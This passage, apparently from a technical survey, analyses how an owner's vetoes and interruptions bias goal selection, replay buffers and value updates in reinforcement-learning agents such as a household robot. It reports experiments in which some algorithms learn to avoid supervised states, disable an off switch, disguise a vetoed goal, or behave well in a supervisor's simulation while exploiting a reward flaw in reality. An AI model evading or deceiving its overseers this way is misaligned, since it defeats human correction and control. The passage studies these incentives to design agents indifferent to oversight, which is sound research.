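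Teodorescu and colleagues deliberately used a similar filter. After each episode, a simulated peer names the achieved goals it considers relevant, and the agent's list of goals converges towards the peer's. The agent learned better with a selective peer than with one that named every achieved goal, because exhaustive feedback filled its memory with trivial goals. The peer was meant to teach the agent, whereas an owner who vetoes goals involving the desk may only want her papers left alone.

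The designer can stop the drift by retraining the generator on everything it proposed, including the vetoed goals. In the calculation above, the desk would then stay at 10 per cent. Retraining on every proposal doesn't work for a generator trained on outcomes, because an early veto leaves no outcome to train on.

### Bandits with unavailable arms

In a related problem, called sleeping bandits, some of a bandit's options, or arms, are temporarily unavailable. *Regret Bounds for Sleeping Experts and Bandits* (Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma, 2010) compares an algorithm with a policy that follows the best fixed ordering of the arms, always taking the highest-ranked one available. The algorithm's regret is how much less reward it earns than this policy.

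Their algorithm for arms with fixed average rewards, AUER, gives each arm j a score of

(average reward of j) + √(8 ln t / n_j),

where t is the round and n_j is how often the algorithm has played j. It tries any available arm it has never played, and otherwise picks the available arm with the highest score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that its regret after T rounds is at most

(66 ln T + O(1)) × Σ 1/(μ_i − μ_{i+1}),

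where μ_1, μ_2 and so on are the true average rewards in descending order, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on T. The guarantee holds even if an adversary decides which arms are available.

This means an overseer can forbid goals in any pattern without permanently confusing the robot about which remaining goal is best. But the bound is loose. With ten goals whose average rewards are 0.1 apart, and ignoring the constant, it exceeds the largest possible loss until the robot has made about 75,000 choices, which would take 20 years at ten tasks a day.

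In the sleeping bandit problem, as defined in *One Arrow, Two Kills* (Gaillard, Saha and Dan, 2022), the learner sees which arms are available before it chooses, whereas a veto comes after the proposal. The robot can go down its ranking until the owner accepts something, and it will execute the same goal as if she had listed the permitted goals first. But the bound doesn't count refusals. If the robot has tried the desk once, by round 900 the desk's exploration term is about 7.4, while rewards never exceed 1, so the robot would propose the desk first every time. It would be better for the owner to give it the list in advance.

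Learning progress violates the assumption of fixed average rewards. Gaillard and colleagues compare weaker guarantees that allow rewards to change arbitrarily. External regret compares the algorithm with each arm only in the rounds when that arm was available. Efficient algorithms can keep it low even if an adversary controls both rewards and availability. No efficient algorithm is known to keep regret low against the best-ordering benchmark in that case.

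External regret can be low even when an algorithm makes bad choices. In an example from Gaillard and colleagues, three arms have losses of 1, 2 and 3 per round. Arms 1 and 2 are available in the first half, and arms 2 and 3 in the second. An algorithm that plays arm 1 and then arm 3 never has positive external regret, because its advantage over arm 2 in the first half offsets its disadvantage in the second. Yet it makes the worse choice in every round of the second half. Gaillard and colleagues propose a stricter measure, internal regret, which compares, for each pair of arms, the learner's results with what it would have got by playing one arm whenever it played the other. Their algorithm keeps internal regret low for any rewards and availabilities.

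If the rewards change arbitrarily but availability is random, the regret bound depends on whether the vetoes are independent of one another. *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (2020) gives a bound that grows as K²√T for K arms that become available independently, and as √(2^K T) otherwise. For 30 goals, √T is multiplied by 900 in the first case and by about 33,000 in the second. The second bound applies if an owner vetoes every goal in the study whenever she is working there, because those vetoes occur together.

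These guarantees may offer little for a goal that the owner rarely permits. Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, prove that every algorithm with the best possible worst-case guarantee can have an arm whose regret is small relative to the total number of rounds but grows in proportion to the number of rounds in which that arm was available. If the owner allows the desk on 100 days out of 10,000, a regret of 100 would be small over the whole period, but it could mean that the robot chose wrongly every time the desk was allowed.

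None of these results shows that the selector is indifferent to vetoes, because they compare it with the best it could do under the owner's restrictions, not with the unvetoed twin. They also assign no value to practising a goal that is never available.

### Vetoes in a language model's context

A language model can also generate goals. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a language model writes each goal as code for a reward function, guided by estimates of how learnable and difficult goals are. The agent then samples these goals according to learning progress. If vetoes counted as failures in such a system, the model would receive falsely high difficulty estimates for desk goals and might respond by writing a series of easier ones.

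Language-model agents can also learn without any change to their weights. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Position* that such an agent's working memory is its context, essentially the text of everything that has happened so far. The agent may also have a long-term memory of facts and past episodes. If the robot proposes the desk and the owner says no, both messages become part of the input for its next proposal.

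That makes the veto an observation. The model draws its next goal from P(g|c), where c is the context, and the veto changes c. The methods that protect Q-learning and Safe Sarsa work by choosing the right update target. Here the weights aren't updated, so no choice of target can keep the veto out of c.

The obvious remedy is to delete the exchange, which gives the model the same context as before and leaves it just as likely to propose the desk again. If that probability is 0.8, the owner has to veto the desk four times on average before she hears a different suggestion. If the model always gives its most likely answer, she never hears one. Training the model to ignore vetoes in its context would have the same result.

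A designer could keep the list of vetoed goals outside the model and use it to discard matching proposals before the owner sees them. This is the advance list from the sleeping-bandit problem. It spares the owner repeated requests and keeps her objections out of the context, but the program has to detect that "tidy the study" may include clearing the desk. The robot's history will still contain no successful attempt at clearing the desk. Liu and van der Schaar describe Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and uses its growing library of skills to plan what to learn next. A robot with a similar library might keep proposing to clear the desk because the library lacked that skill, much as the novelty counter did.

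Long-term memory makes deletion harder. Liu and van der Schaar also describe agents that reflect on their experiences and store general conclusions that shape later plans. After a few vetoes, the household robot might write a note that its owner dislikes having her papers touched. Deleting the original messages would leave that note and any plans based on it in place. To remove the vetoes' influence, the designer would have to record which memories each note came from and delete or rewrite every note that depended on a veto.

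Pappalardo and colleagues avoid the problem by querying their language model before training starts, when there are no vetoes to put in the context. That is possible only if the designer knows the goals in advance. A model that keeps inventing goals needs a record of what the agent has done so far, and the vetoes have shaped that record.

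## Replay buffers: deleted, relabelled and missing experience

A replay buffer is easier to edit than a language model's context, and a designer could try deleting every episode that contains a veto. Whether this distorts learning depends on what prompted the vetoes. The buffer would also still lack the attempts that vetoes prevented, though data from other goals can sometimes replace them. The effects on the household robot again follow from published algorithms, but the numbers in the example are invented.

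### When deletion is harmless

El Mhamdi and colleagues refer to a small example in which deleting interrupted episodes makes an agent choose the worse of two actions, a and b. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to a state with two random endings. The better ending gives a reward of 2/3 and the average over both is 1/3, so a is worth γ/3 and the agent should choose b. If an overseer interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the worse ending, and the designer deletes those episodes, only the better ending remains in the data. The estimate for a then rises to 2γ/3, and the agent switches to a, the action that leads to interruptions.

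More exploration does not fix this. If the two endings are equally likely and the worse one has zero reward, deleting a fraction p of the bad episodes gives an estimate of γ × (2/3)/(2 − p), which exceeds γ/2 when p > 2/3. At p = 0.9, the data still include every state, but the agent prefers the wrong action.

A theorem by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, explains why. Q-learning from a fixed buffer converges to the optimal values of the world that the buffer describes, in which the transition probabilities are

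p(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / Σ N(s,a,·),

where N(s,a,s′) is the number of stored transitions in which action a in state s led to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Deletion does no harm if it leaves these proportions alone. In the example, it removes every step into the worse ending, so the agent learns about a world where that ending never happens.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' own method, which they call pruning, removes only the interrupted steps and keeps the rest of the episode. In their model, the state and the chosen action can affect whether an interruption takes effect, but the result of the action cannot. Let Θ be 1 if an interruption takes effect at a given step and 0 otherwise. For a single agent, this assumption means that

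P(Θ|s,a,r,s′) = P(Θ|s,a),

and it follows that P(r,s′|s,a,Θ=0) = P(r,s′|s,a). The steps that remain after pruning therefore show the same mix of results as all steps together. Their Lemma 1 extends this to several agents. In the example, pruning would keep the step into the worse ending, because the interruption came only after the agent had arrived there.

The same reasoning gives a rule for goals, with a whole attempt in place of a single step. Let Y be the outcome of an attempt at goal g from state s, and let K be 1 if the designer keeps the record. The kept attempts give the right success rate if

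P(K|Y,s,g) = P(K|s,g).

Early vetoes usually meet this condition, because the owner decides before there is any outcome to react to. If the designer deletes the dishwasher episode that followed a veto on the desk, the estimated success rate for the dishwasher is based on less data but is not biased. Early vetoes can fail the condition when the owner responds to something the robot does not record. If she vetoes the desk only when it is piled high, and the pile is not part of the robot's state, the remaining attempts are the easy ones and the estimated success rate is too high for desks in general.

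Late vetoes cause more trouble. Suppose the robot succeeds at the desk half the time, and the owner stops every attempt that is about to fail. If the designer deletes those attempts, only successes are left, and the estimated competence is 1.0 instead of 0.5. A selector based on learning progress would then treat the desk as mastered. The table compares deletion with recording each vetoed attempt as a failure, and the true competence is 0.5 in every row.

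| Attempts that the owner stops | Estimate if deleted | Estimate if recorded as failures |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All that would fail | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All that would fail and a fifth of the others | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Any, with a 5 per cent chance each minute | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The last row assumes that successful attempts take 10 minutes and failing ones take 30. The owner ignores how the attempt is going, but she is more likely to stop a failing one because it lasts longer. If the designer knew her rate of 5 per cent per minute, he could correct the estimate by weighting each completed success by 1.7 and each completed failure by 4.7, the inverse of their chances of running to the end. In the other rows, the right entry depends on what would have happened without the veto, which nobody observed.

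Every step before a late veto is an accurate record of what an action did, so the designer can keep those steps for value learning. The designer can leave the outcome of the attempt blank, because learning the value function doesn't require knowing how the attempt would have ended.

### Learning a goal without pursuing it

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced a widely used way to learn about one goal from an attempt at another. The agent stores each transition with the goal it was pursuing, and again with one or more goals it happened to achieve, computing the reward separately for each goal. An off-policy method can use the same transition for any goal because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

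In one test, an agent had to turn a random row of bits into a target row by flipping one bit at a time, and the reward changed only when every bit matched. Standard deep Q-learning, which stores its values in a neural network, could handle rows of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it could handle 50. A row of 50 bits has about 10^15 possible states, far more than any agent can visit. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that a network trained this way can learn to reach goals it never observed during training.

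An agent can also use every step to update its values for every goal, as Kaelbling proposed in 1993. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) made this practical for larger sets of goals. Its network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action, so one pass covers all goals. With 512 goals, it ran 34 per cent slower than a method that updates a single goal. Relabelling each step 512 times was a further 264 times slower.

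The usual Q-learning target for a goal does not depend on which goal the agent was pursuing or whether anyone vetoed it. A robot can therefore learn the correct values for a strictly vetoed goal g if, while pursuing other goals, it keeps trying every action in every state that matters for g, and if it can compute the reward for g from its stored data. In a finite world, Q-learning with the usual learning rates then converges to the correct Q(s,a,g), even though the robot never pursues g. This does not require the owner to tolerate ignored vetoes, as the schedules for θ do.

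The missing experience is usually close to the goal. In the world with 1,000 states and 5 actions, the robot's other jobs might take it through 4,800 of the 5,000 state-action pairs. It learns the way to the study by collecting laundry there, and how to handle paper at the kitchen table. The missing 200 pairs probably involve lifting folders off the desk, because no other goal gives the robot a reason to do that. They also include the step that earns the reward. If no stored transition ends with a cleared desk and the estimates start at zero, every target for the desk goal is zero and the robot learns nothing useful about it.

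A single accidental success could change this, because repeated updates would pass its value back along every route the robot knows. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that in a world without randomness, one stored transition is enough to describe a state-action pair exactly.

The robot must also be able to tell from its records that the desk was clear. The scoring function for that goal may need information that the buffer lacks, such as a view of the desk. In some systems, someone else supplies the labels, such as the simulated peer in Teodorescu and colleagues' work. An agent without these labels scored 4 on average, compared with 72 for the standard agent, though it also lacked the standard agent's specialised buffer. If the owner's veto also removed the desk from the list of labels, the robot would lose its best source of information about desks.

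Relabelling can also make the robot competent at a goal its owner has forbidden. This does no harm if she only wants her papers left alone, and the robot will be more useful if she later lifts the veto. But it is a problem if she vetoed opening the medicine cabinet because she doesn't want the robot to be able to open it. The robot can still learn how from practice with other cupboards, even though the veto stops it from pursuing that goal. If the designer excluded the goal from relabelling, the robot would learn less about it than its unvetoed twin, and a shared network might still generalise from the other cupboards.

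### Relabelling in a world with chance

Hindsight relabelling chooses a goal after seeing what happened, so it can distort the data much as deleting failures does. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove this with an example in which one action sends the agent to a random state and leaves it stuck there. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling can treat that state as the goal and the action as a good way to reach it. The method therefore overestimates the action's value for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose that action every time. They also prove that relabelling is unbiased in a deterministic world where the agent can reach every target from every starting state.

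A strict veto can make the bias worse. Suppose a quick shove clears the desk one time in ten and otherwise scatters the papers, ending the attempt either way. Each robot makes 200 shoves. The twin without vetoes makes half of them while pursuing the desk goal, and the vetoed robot makes all of them while pursuing other goals. Both store each shove under the original goal and under the goal it achieved.

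The twin has 100 shoves stored under its original desk goal, 10 of them successful. Relabelling adds another 20 successes, so it estimates the success rate at 30/120. The vetoed robot has only the 20 relabelled successes and no failures.

| Method | Estimate without vetoes | Estimate with a strict veto |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight relabelling | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| All-goals updates | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The veto changes the estimate, even though it isn't in the update rule, because a failed shove counts against the desk goal only if the robot was pursuing that goal at the time. All-goals updates avoid this problem by counting every shove for every goal, whatever the result.

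Researchers have proposed several other repairs. *USHER* (2022) reweights the relabelled data to remove the bias, and reports higher success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes. Blier and Ollivier's unbiased algorithms also work in such environments, but their updates are noisier than in ordinary relabelling, and the tests used only toy problems. *ARCHER* (2018) instead attributes the bias to a false assumption in relabelling, that the agent would have taken the same action under the new goal, and compensates by changing the rewards for relabelled steps. That explanation fits the example of the vetoed desk less well, because Q-learning estimates an action's value regardless of how likely the agent was to choose it.

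*Goal-Conditioned Q-Learning as Knowledge Distillation* (2022) identifies a similar bias in a related method, again only where the same action can have different results. A house with an owner in it is far from deterministic, though a simulated robot arm may be nearly so.

### What neural networks do with missing data

The convergence argument for the vetoed goal assumes a table with a separate entry for each state, action and goal. If the data are uneven, some entries improve more slowly, but they do not interfere with one another. A neural network uses the same weights for all of them. It also estimates values for actions it has never seen in a given state, and those estimates may be badly wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. Q-learning is especially vulnerable because its target uses the highest estimate, which may be the highest only because it is wrong.

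Three experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, tested how well an agent using a standard off-policy algorithm could learn only from data that another agent collected. One data set contained a million steps with a lot of random exploration, and another contained a million steps by a trained expert. In the remaining experiment, both agents learned at the same time from the same growing buffer. In all three, the agent that only learned did significantly worse than the one that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

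An agent that overrates an action normally tries it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. The agents that only learned could not make this correction. Under a strict early veto, the robot can't correct its estimates about the desk this way either, because it never acts on what it learns about that goal from relabelled data.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect on 57 Atari games. They trained pairs of networks with different random starting weights on identical batches of data in the same order. Only one network in each pair, the active one, chose the actions. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75 per cent of states on average. In about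 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the error grew during training.

Giving the passive network the active network's update targets eliminated the overestimation but left most of the performance gap, so good targets alone are not enough for a network that never acts. More random exploration by the active network helped because it made the actions in the data more varied. A larger buffer mostly delayed the passive network's decline.

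In another experiment, the researchers froze a trained network and let an identical copy continue learning from the frozen network's play. The copy started out as good as the original but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. A robot that could clear the desk before the veto might likewise lose the skill while it trained on other data. The comparison is imperfect because the passive networks never acted, whereas the robot keeps acting on its other goals and may correct some shared errors that way. The experiments show that the risk is real but do not measure how large it would be for a vetoed goal.

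Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, BCQ, considers only actions that resemble those in the data for similar states. It matched or outperformed the agent that collected the data in all their tasks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that other algorithms failed to match the data-collecting policy on several Atari games, and that a version of BCQ outperformed those algorithms. For the household robot, BCQ would guard against wildly inaccurate estimates for the desk, but it would restrict any plan for clearing the desk to movements like those the robot had already made there.

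Matthews and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2026. In the game Craftax, their all-goals network outperformed goal-conditioned networks, which take the goal as an input, on a set of 512 goals but not on a set of 136. It did well on hard goals but sometimes worse on easy ones, and they attribute the weaker results to the network having to prepare values for every goal at once. They therefore trained a conventional goal-conditioned network alongside it, and the combination did well on both sets.

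When the agent achieves a difficult goal by accident, the all-goals network forms a rough estimate of how to reach it. When the agent later has to pursue that goal, the estimate is sometimes good enough for it to succeed, and the conventional network learns from the success. A strict veto would stop the robot from pursuing the goal, so it would have only the rough estimate until its owner lifted the veto. Matthews and colleagues drew the goals to pursue uniformly from the whole set, so their results do not show how well an agent learns a goal it never pursues.

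### Choosing what to replay

The simplest agents draw stored transitions uniformly. Prioritised replay draws some more often, typically those whose last estimate was furthest from its target. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that a designer can combine it with relabelling. When outcomes depend on chance, however, prioritised replay favours surprising results. If the shove clears the desk one time in ten and the agent replays each success five times as often as each failure, it estimates the success rate at 5/14, or about 0.36, unless the designer gives less weight to the transitions it replays more often. A late veto recorded as a failure can also be surprising, and the agent would then replay that mistaken record more often than most others.

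How often the agent replays each goal also matters. Teodorescu and colleagues compared two agents. One picked a goal uniformly at random and then a stored attempt at it, while the other picked goals in proportion to their number of stored transitions. The first had a mean score of 72 and the second 50. On the hardest goals, they scored 51 and 17, although results varied widely between each agent's ten runs.

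A veto makes its goal rare in the buffer, so this choice would greatly affect how much the agent trains on the desk. Suppose the buffer holds 10 attempts at the desk and 1,000 attempts of similar length at each of nine other goals. If the agent draws transitions uniformly, the desk gets about 0.1 per cent of the training. If it draws goals uniformly, the desk gets 10 per cent, but the agent replays each desk attempt 100 times as often as any other attempt, and the network may memorise the details of those ten.

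Even those ten attempts will eventually disappear if the buffer discards its oldest data when full, as many do. If the buffer holds a million transitions and the robot adds 10,000 a day, its last experience of pursuing the desk is gone 100 days after a strict veto begins. The designer can prevent this by reserving some space for each goal.

To keep a network from fitting frequently visited states too closely, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggested replaying steps more often if they came long after the last interruption, but they did not test this. The rule depends only on what happened before a step, not on its result, so it should not distort the proportions in which an action's results appear, provided the state includes everything relevant. It would give less weight to episodes in which the robot begins the dishwasher task in the study because its owner has just sent it away.

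A more direct correction is to weight each episode by the probability that the selector proposed its goal divided by the probability that the robot executed it. In the earlier example with θ = 0.9, each desk episode gets a weight of 0.70/0.07, or 10, and each dishwasher episode gets 0.25/0.88, or 0.28. This restores the mix of goals the selector proposed, but it has the same limits as inverse-probability weighting of competence records.

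### What the buffer should record

These corrections require information that an ordinary buffer of states and actions does not contain, so the designer would need to add five fields to each episode's record.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Proposed goal | Checking whether vetoes change what the selector proposes |
| Executed goal | Crediting the outcome to the goal that the robot actually pursued |
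| Veto flag | Separating attempts that the owner stopped from attempts that failed |
| Time of the veto | Telling early vetoes from late ones, and keeping the steps before a late veto |
| Selection probabilities | Weighting episodes to correct for the vetoes |

The veto flag should show both whether the owner issued a veto and whether it took effect. When θ is below 1, attempts that went ahead despite a veto are especially valuable, because they are often the only real attempts at the goal. The designer has to save the selection probabilities at the time of the choice, because the selector keeps changing and they can't be reliably reconstructed later. The saved values should include the probabilities of each proposal, of compliance and of each fallback goal.

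The buffer doesn't need to store rewards if the agent computes them when it draws a transition for training, as in the version of hindsight relabelling that *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes. The designer can then add or withdraw a training goal without rewriting the buffer, as long as the stored states contain enough detail to compute rewards for that goal.

The program that selects and weights the training data should have access to the veto fields, but the networks should not receive them as inputs. A value network that received the veto flag could learn different values for vetoed and unvetoed episodes, and a goal selector that received it could learn to predict which proposals the owner would reject.

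## Which value updates ignore vetoes

Two learners can train on the same stored transitions and learn different values, because their update targets are computed from different next choices. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt worked out the consequences for overridden actions. The applications to goals below are derived from published update rules, and the household robot's numbers are again invented.

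### Actions that someone else can change

Langlois and Everitt add one component to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), an action selection function P_A(a|π,s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action MDP. The policy the agent learns is the virtual policy, and its behaviour after any modification is the empirical policy.

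The 2016 interruption operator is one possible P_A. Others can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. The framework therefore also covers a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activations before letting it act, a damaged motor that no longer responds to some commands, and a policy that changes slightly when engineers compress it to fit smaller hardware. It covers goal vetoes if goals replace actions, the selector's proposal probabilities serve as the virtual policy, and the veto operator serves as P_A.

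### Four objectives that come apart

In an ordinary MDP, several definitions of a good policy lead to the same behaviour. Langlois and Everitt show that these definitions lead to different behaviour once someone can change the agent's actions.

The most direct objective is reward maximisation. The learner looks for the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γ^t R_t | π], with each action drawn from P_A(·|π,s).

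Evolution strategies try out many slightly different policies and move towards those with the highest total reward, regardless of what produced it. If an override lowers that total, the search favours policies that avoid the override.

The other three objectives define values Q(s,a) and a policy that picks the action with the highest value. They differ only in which action a′ they use for the next state s′.

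Bellman optimality: Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,·)]

Virtual policy value: Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

Empirical policy value: Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A(·|π,s′)

Q-learning is designed to solve the first of these equations, Safe Sarsa (which the 2021 paper calls Virtual Sarsa) the second, and ordinary Sarsa the third. The first two equations don't contain P_A, so their solution is the best policy for a world without an overseer, no matter what the actual overseer does.

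The empirical objective includes the effect of overrides at later steps but is calculated as if the current choice will always go ahead. This gives an agent a reason to avoid states where people override it (an adversarial state incentive) but no reason to disguise what it is about to do (an adversarial policy incentive). Reward maximisation creates both incentives, and the other two objectives create neither. A household robot with a Sarsa selector could therefore learn to keep away from the study, while one trained by an evolution strategy could also learn to call the desk goal "tidy the study".

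The empirical objective sometimes has no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, one action is always worth 2, another is always worth −2, and a third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, with γ = 0.9. The overseer replaces the third action with the second only if the agent is certain to choose the third. While the agent is less than certain, the third action is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. But once it does, the third action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should stop choosing it. An owner who vetoed goals only after they became predictable could similarly make a Sarsa selector alternate between adopting a goal and abandoning it.

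Their main convergence theorem covers any learner that keeps a table of values and whose target has the form r + γQ(s′,a′). If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the rule for picking a′ settles down over time, and consistent values for that rule exist, then the estimates converge to those values. To predict how an overseer will affect the values such a learner converges to, one only has to look at how its update picks a′.

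Safe Sarsa is on-policy, because it learns the value of its own current policy, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. This is a counterexample to the explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to one being off-policy and the other on-policy.

### What the algorithms did under supervision

Langlois and Everitt tested the four objectives in a small task where a supervisor checks the agent in simulation. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses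 3.

Each algorithm trained for ten million steps in each of 100 runs and reached the same policy every time. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Prefers to work in | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Safe Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
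| Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Safe Sarsa run into the supervisor's check every time, while Sarsa retreats to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy needs far more training data, but it finds a policy that behaves well in the simulation, exploits the flaw in reality, and earns more than the 1.8 an honest agent would average.

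According to Langlois and Everitt, the two lowest-scoring agents are arguably the best to have, because the overseer can see from their behaviour that the reward is flawed. The same argument applies to a robot that keeps proposing the desk. Its owner has to keep refusing, but she can see that it still disagrees with her.

Two more tasks came from the 2017 gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random actions then replace 90 per cent of the agent's choices and usually take the agent away from the goal.

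| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The paper reports 10 runs per algorithm in one place and 15 in another. The off-switch result for Safe Sarsa is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Individual runs switched between strategies during training, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

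No algorithm did well on both the supervisor task and the whisky task. An update that ignores the supervisor's override also ignores the effect of the whisky, since both replace the agent's choice with another. A household robot has the same problem if mopping leaves the floor so wet that its wheels slip and half of its trips end in the wrong room. If Q-learning records each trip under the room the robot reached, the robot will learn accurate values for every trip but never learn that mopping reduces its control over its movements.

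A designer can treat vetoes and slips differently by changing which goal the robot records. If the robot stores the goal it chose before the modification, Q-learning treats the slip as part of how the world responds to that choice. The robot should therefore store the executed goal after a veto and the chosen goal after a slip, which requires software that can reliably tell the two apart. Langlois and Everitt also note that the method works only if the modification depends solely on the current state and the agent's choice there. It therefore couldn't represent the supervisor in the simulation task, who reacts to what the agent would do elsewhere.

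### What it costs to ignore a veto

Suppose the household robot is in the hallway, choosing between two rooms. In the kitchen it can load the dishwasher, which is worth 0.6, and its owner never objects. In the study it can clear the desk, which is worth 1, but she vetoes that goal half the time. When she does, the robot waits, which is worth 0. The values match the warehouse robot's, and there is no discounting.

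A target that uses executed goals gives the study a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The robot learns to prefer the kitchen, and its owner hears fewer proposals about the desk. A target that takes the maximum over all goals gives the study a value of 1, so the robot goes there. It then earns 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than in the kitchen.

In this example, the robot loses 0.1 per choice because it is indifferent to vetoes. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws modified-action processes as causal graphs, makes the general point that an agent does worse if it ignores what it knows about how others override its decisions. The size of the loss depends on how often the owner objects. If she vetoed the desk 90 per cent of the time, the study would yield 0.1 and the robot would lose 0.5 per choice.

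The loss also depends on the fallback. If the robot had something to do in the study worth more than 0.2, such as emptying the waste-paper basket, the study would yield more than 0.6 even with half of the desk proposals vetoed. The robot would then go to the study under either target. The executed-goal target would still undervalue the study, but the error would no longer change the robot's choice. Offering a useful fallback close to the vetoed goal is therefore an easy way for an owner to limit the damage from a biased update.

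The label stored with each reward matters as much as the update target. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems that replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones, and lists four ways to record a replacement. The agent can learn from the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalized proposal and the executed action. If the robot used Q-learning but stored the proposed goal, half of its desk records would have a reward of 0, and the desk and the study would each have a value of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.2 for each veto, both values would fall to 0.4.

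In experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty improved training. The penalty makes sense when the safety filter is permanent, because an agent that stops proposing forbidden actions wastes less effort. But an owner who wants the robot's proposals to be independent of her vetoes should leave the penalty out.

### Masking the choice and masking the target

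Many systems handle forbidden options with a mask, which removes them before the agent picks the option with the highest value. A designer can apply the mask when the agent chooses what to do, which prevents it from pursuing a vetoed goal. The designer can also, or instead, apply it when the agent computes the maximum in the update target, which changes what the agent learns.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a small branching world. The upper branch leads through an unsafe state to a return of 3, or safely to a return of 1. The lower branch leads safely to a return of 2. An agent with a mask only on its choices learns that the upper branch is worth 3 and takes it. The mask then blocks the unsafe step, so the agent gets only 1. If the mask is also applied in the update target, the learned value of the upper branch falls to 1, and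 the agent takes the lower branch and gets 2.

They also trained agents to change lanes on a simulated motorway, subject to rules about safety, keeping right and comfort. The agent whose learning target excluded forbidden actions obeyed every rule and drove close to its desired speed. The agent that applied the rules only when choosing actions never changed lanes in any training run and performed worst of all the methods.

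Kalweit and colleagues want the agent to learn the constraint, so they count this as a success for masking the target, but for an overseer who wants indifference, it is a reason to be wary of masking. If the owner always vetoes the desk and the robot masks it in the target, the study's value falls to 0 and the robot stops going there. If she vetoes it half the time and the mask follows her decisions, half the targets are 1 and half are 0, so they average 0.5, the same value the executed-goal target gave.

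When the mask applies only to the choice, the target still includes the value of clearing the desk, and the study's value stays at 1. The veto doesn't appear in the update, though the robot still needs data about the desk.

A designer who borrows a masking method from research on safe learning may well mask the update target unintentionally. Krasowski and colleagues describe masking in deep Q-networks as restricting both the agent's choice of action and the maximum in the target. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) restricts every component of learning to a safe set of states, including data collection, the target and the final policy. Such methods can be off-policy and still learn values that reflect every constraint the overseer imposes, so neither the on-policy nor the off-policy label reliably shows whether a method ignores vetoes.

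### Algorithm by algorithm

The table classifies common algorithms by the choices that enter their updates. It assumes that the agent stores executed goals, keeps trying every goal, and receives rewards that don't depend on its past practice. "Proved" applies only to learners that store their values in a lookup table. None of the proofs covers neural networks, where uneven data can cause errors even if the target is right.

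| Algorithm | What the update uses | Response to vetoes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next choice | Ignores them | Proved and tested |
| Safe Sarsa | A next choice drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them | Proved and tested |
| Sarsa | The next choice executed | Avoids supervised states | Proved and tested |
| Expected Sarsa | An average over the agent's own policy | Ignores them | Inferred |
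| Soft actor-critic | A new draw from the agent's own policy | Ignores them | Inferred |
| Uncorrected multi-step returns | Several executed choices in a row | Avoids supervised states | Inferred |
| Retrace | Executed choices, reweighted | Ignores them | Inferred |
| Goal-level Q-learning | The best next goal once a pursuit ends | Ignores early vetoes, absorbs late ones | Inferred |
| Policy gradients | Rewards that followed executed choices | Changes, not always to its advantage | One algorithm tested in one task |
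| Evolution strategies | Total reward of a whole policy | Avoids supervised states and shapes its policy | Proved for the objective, tested |

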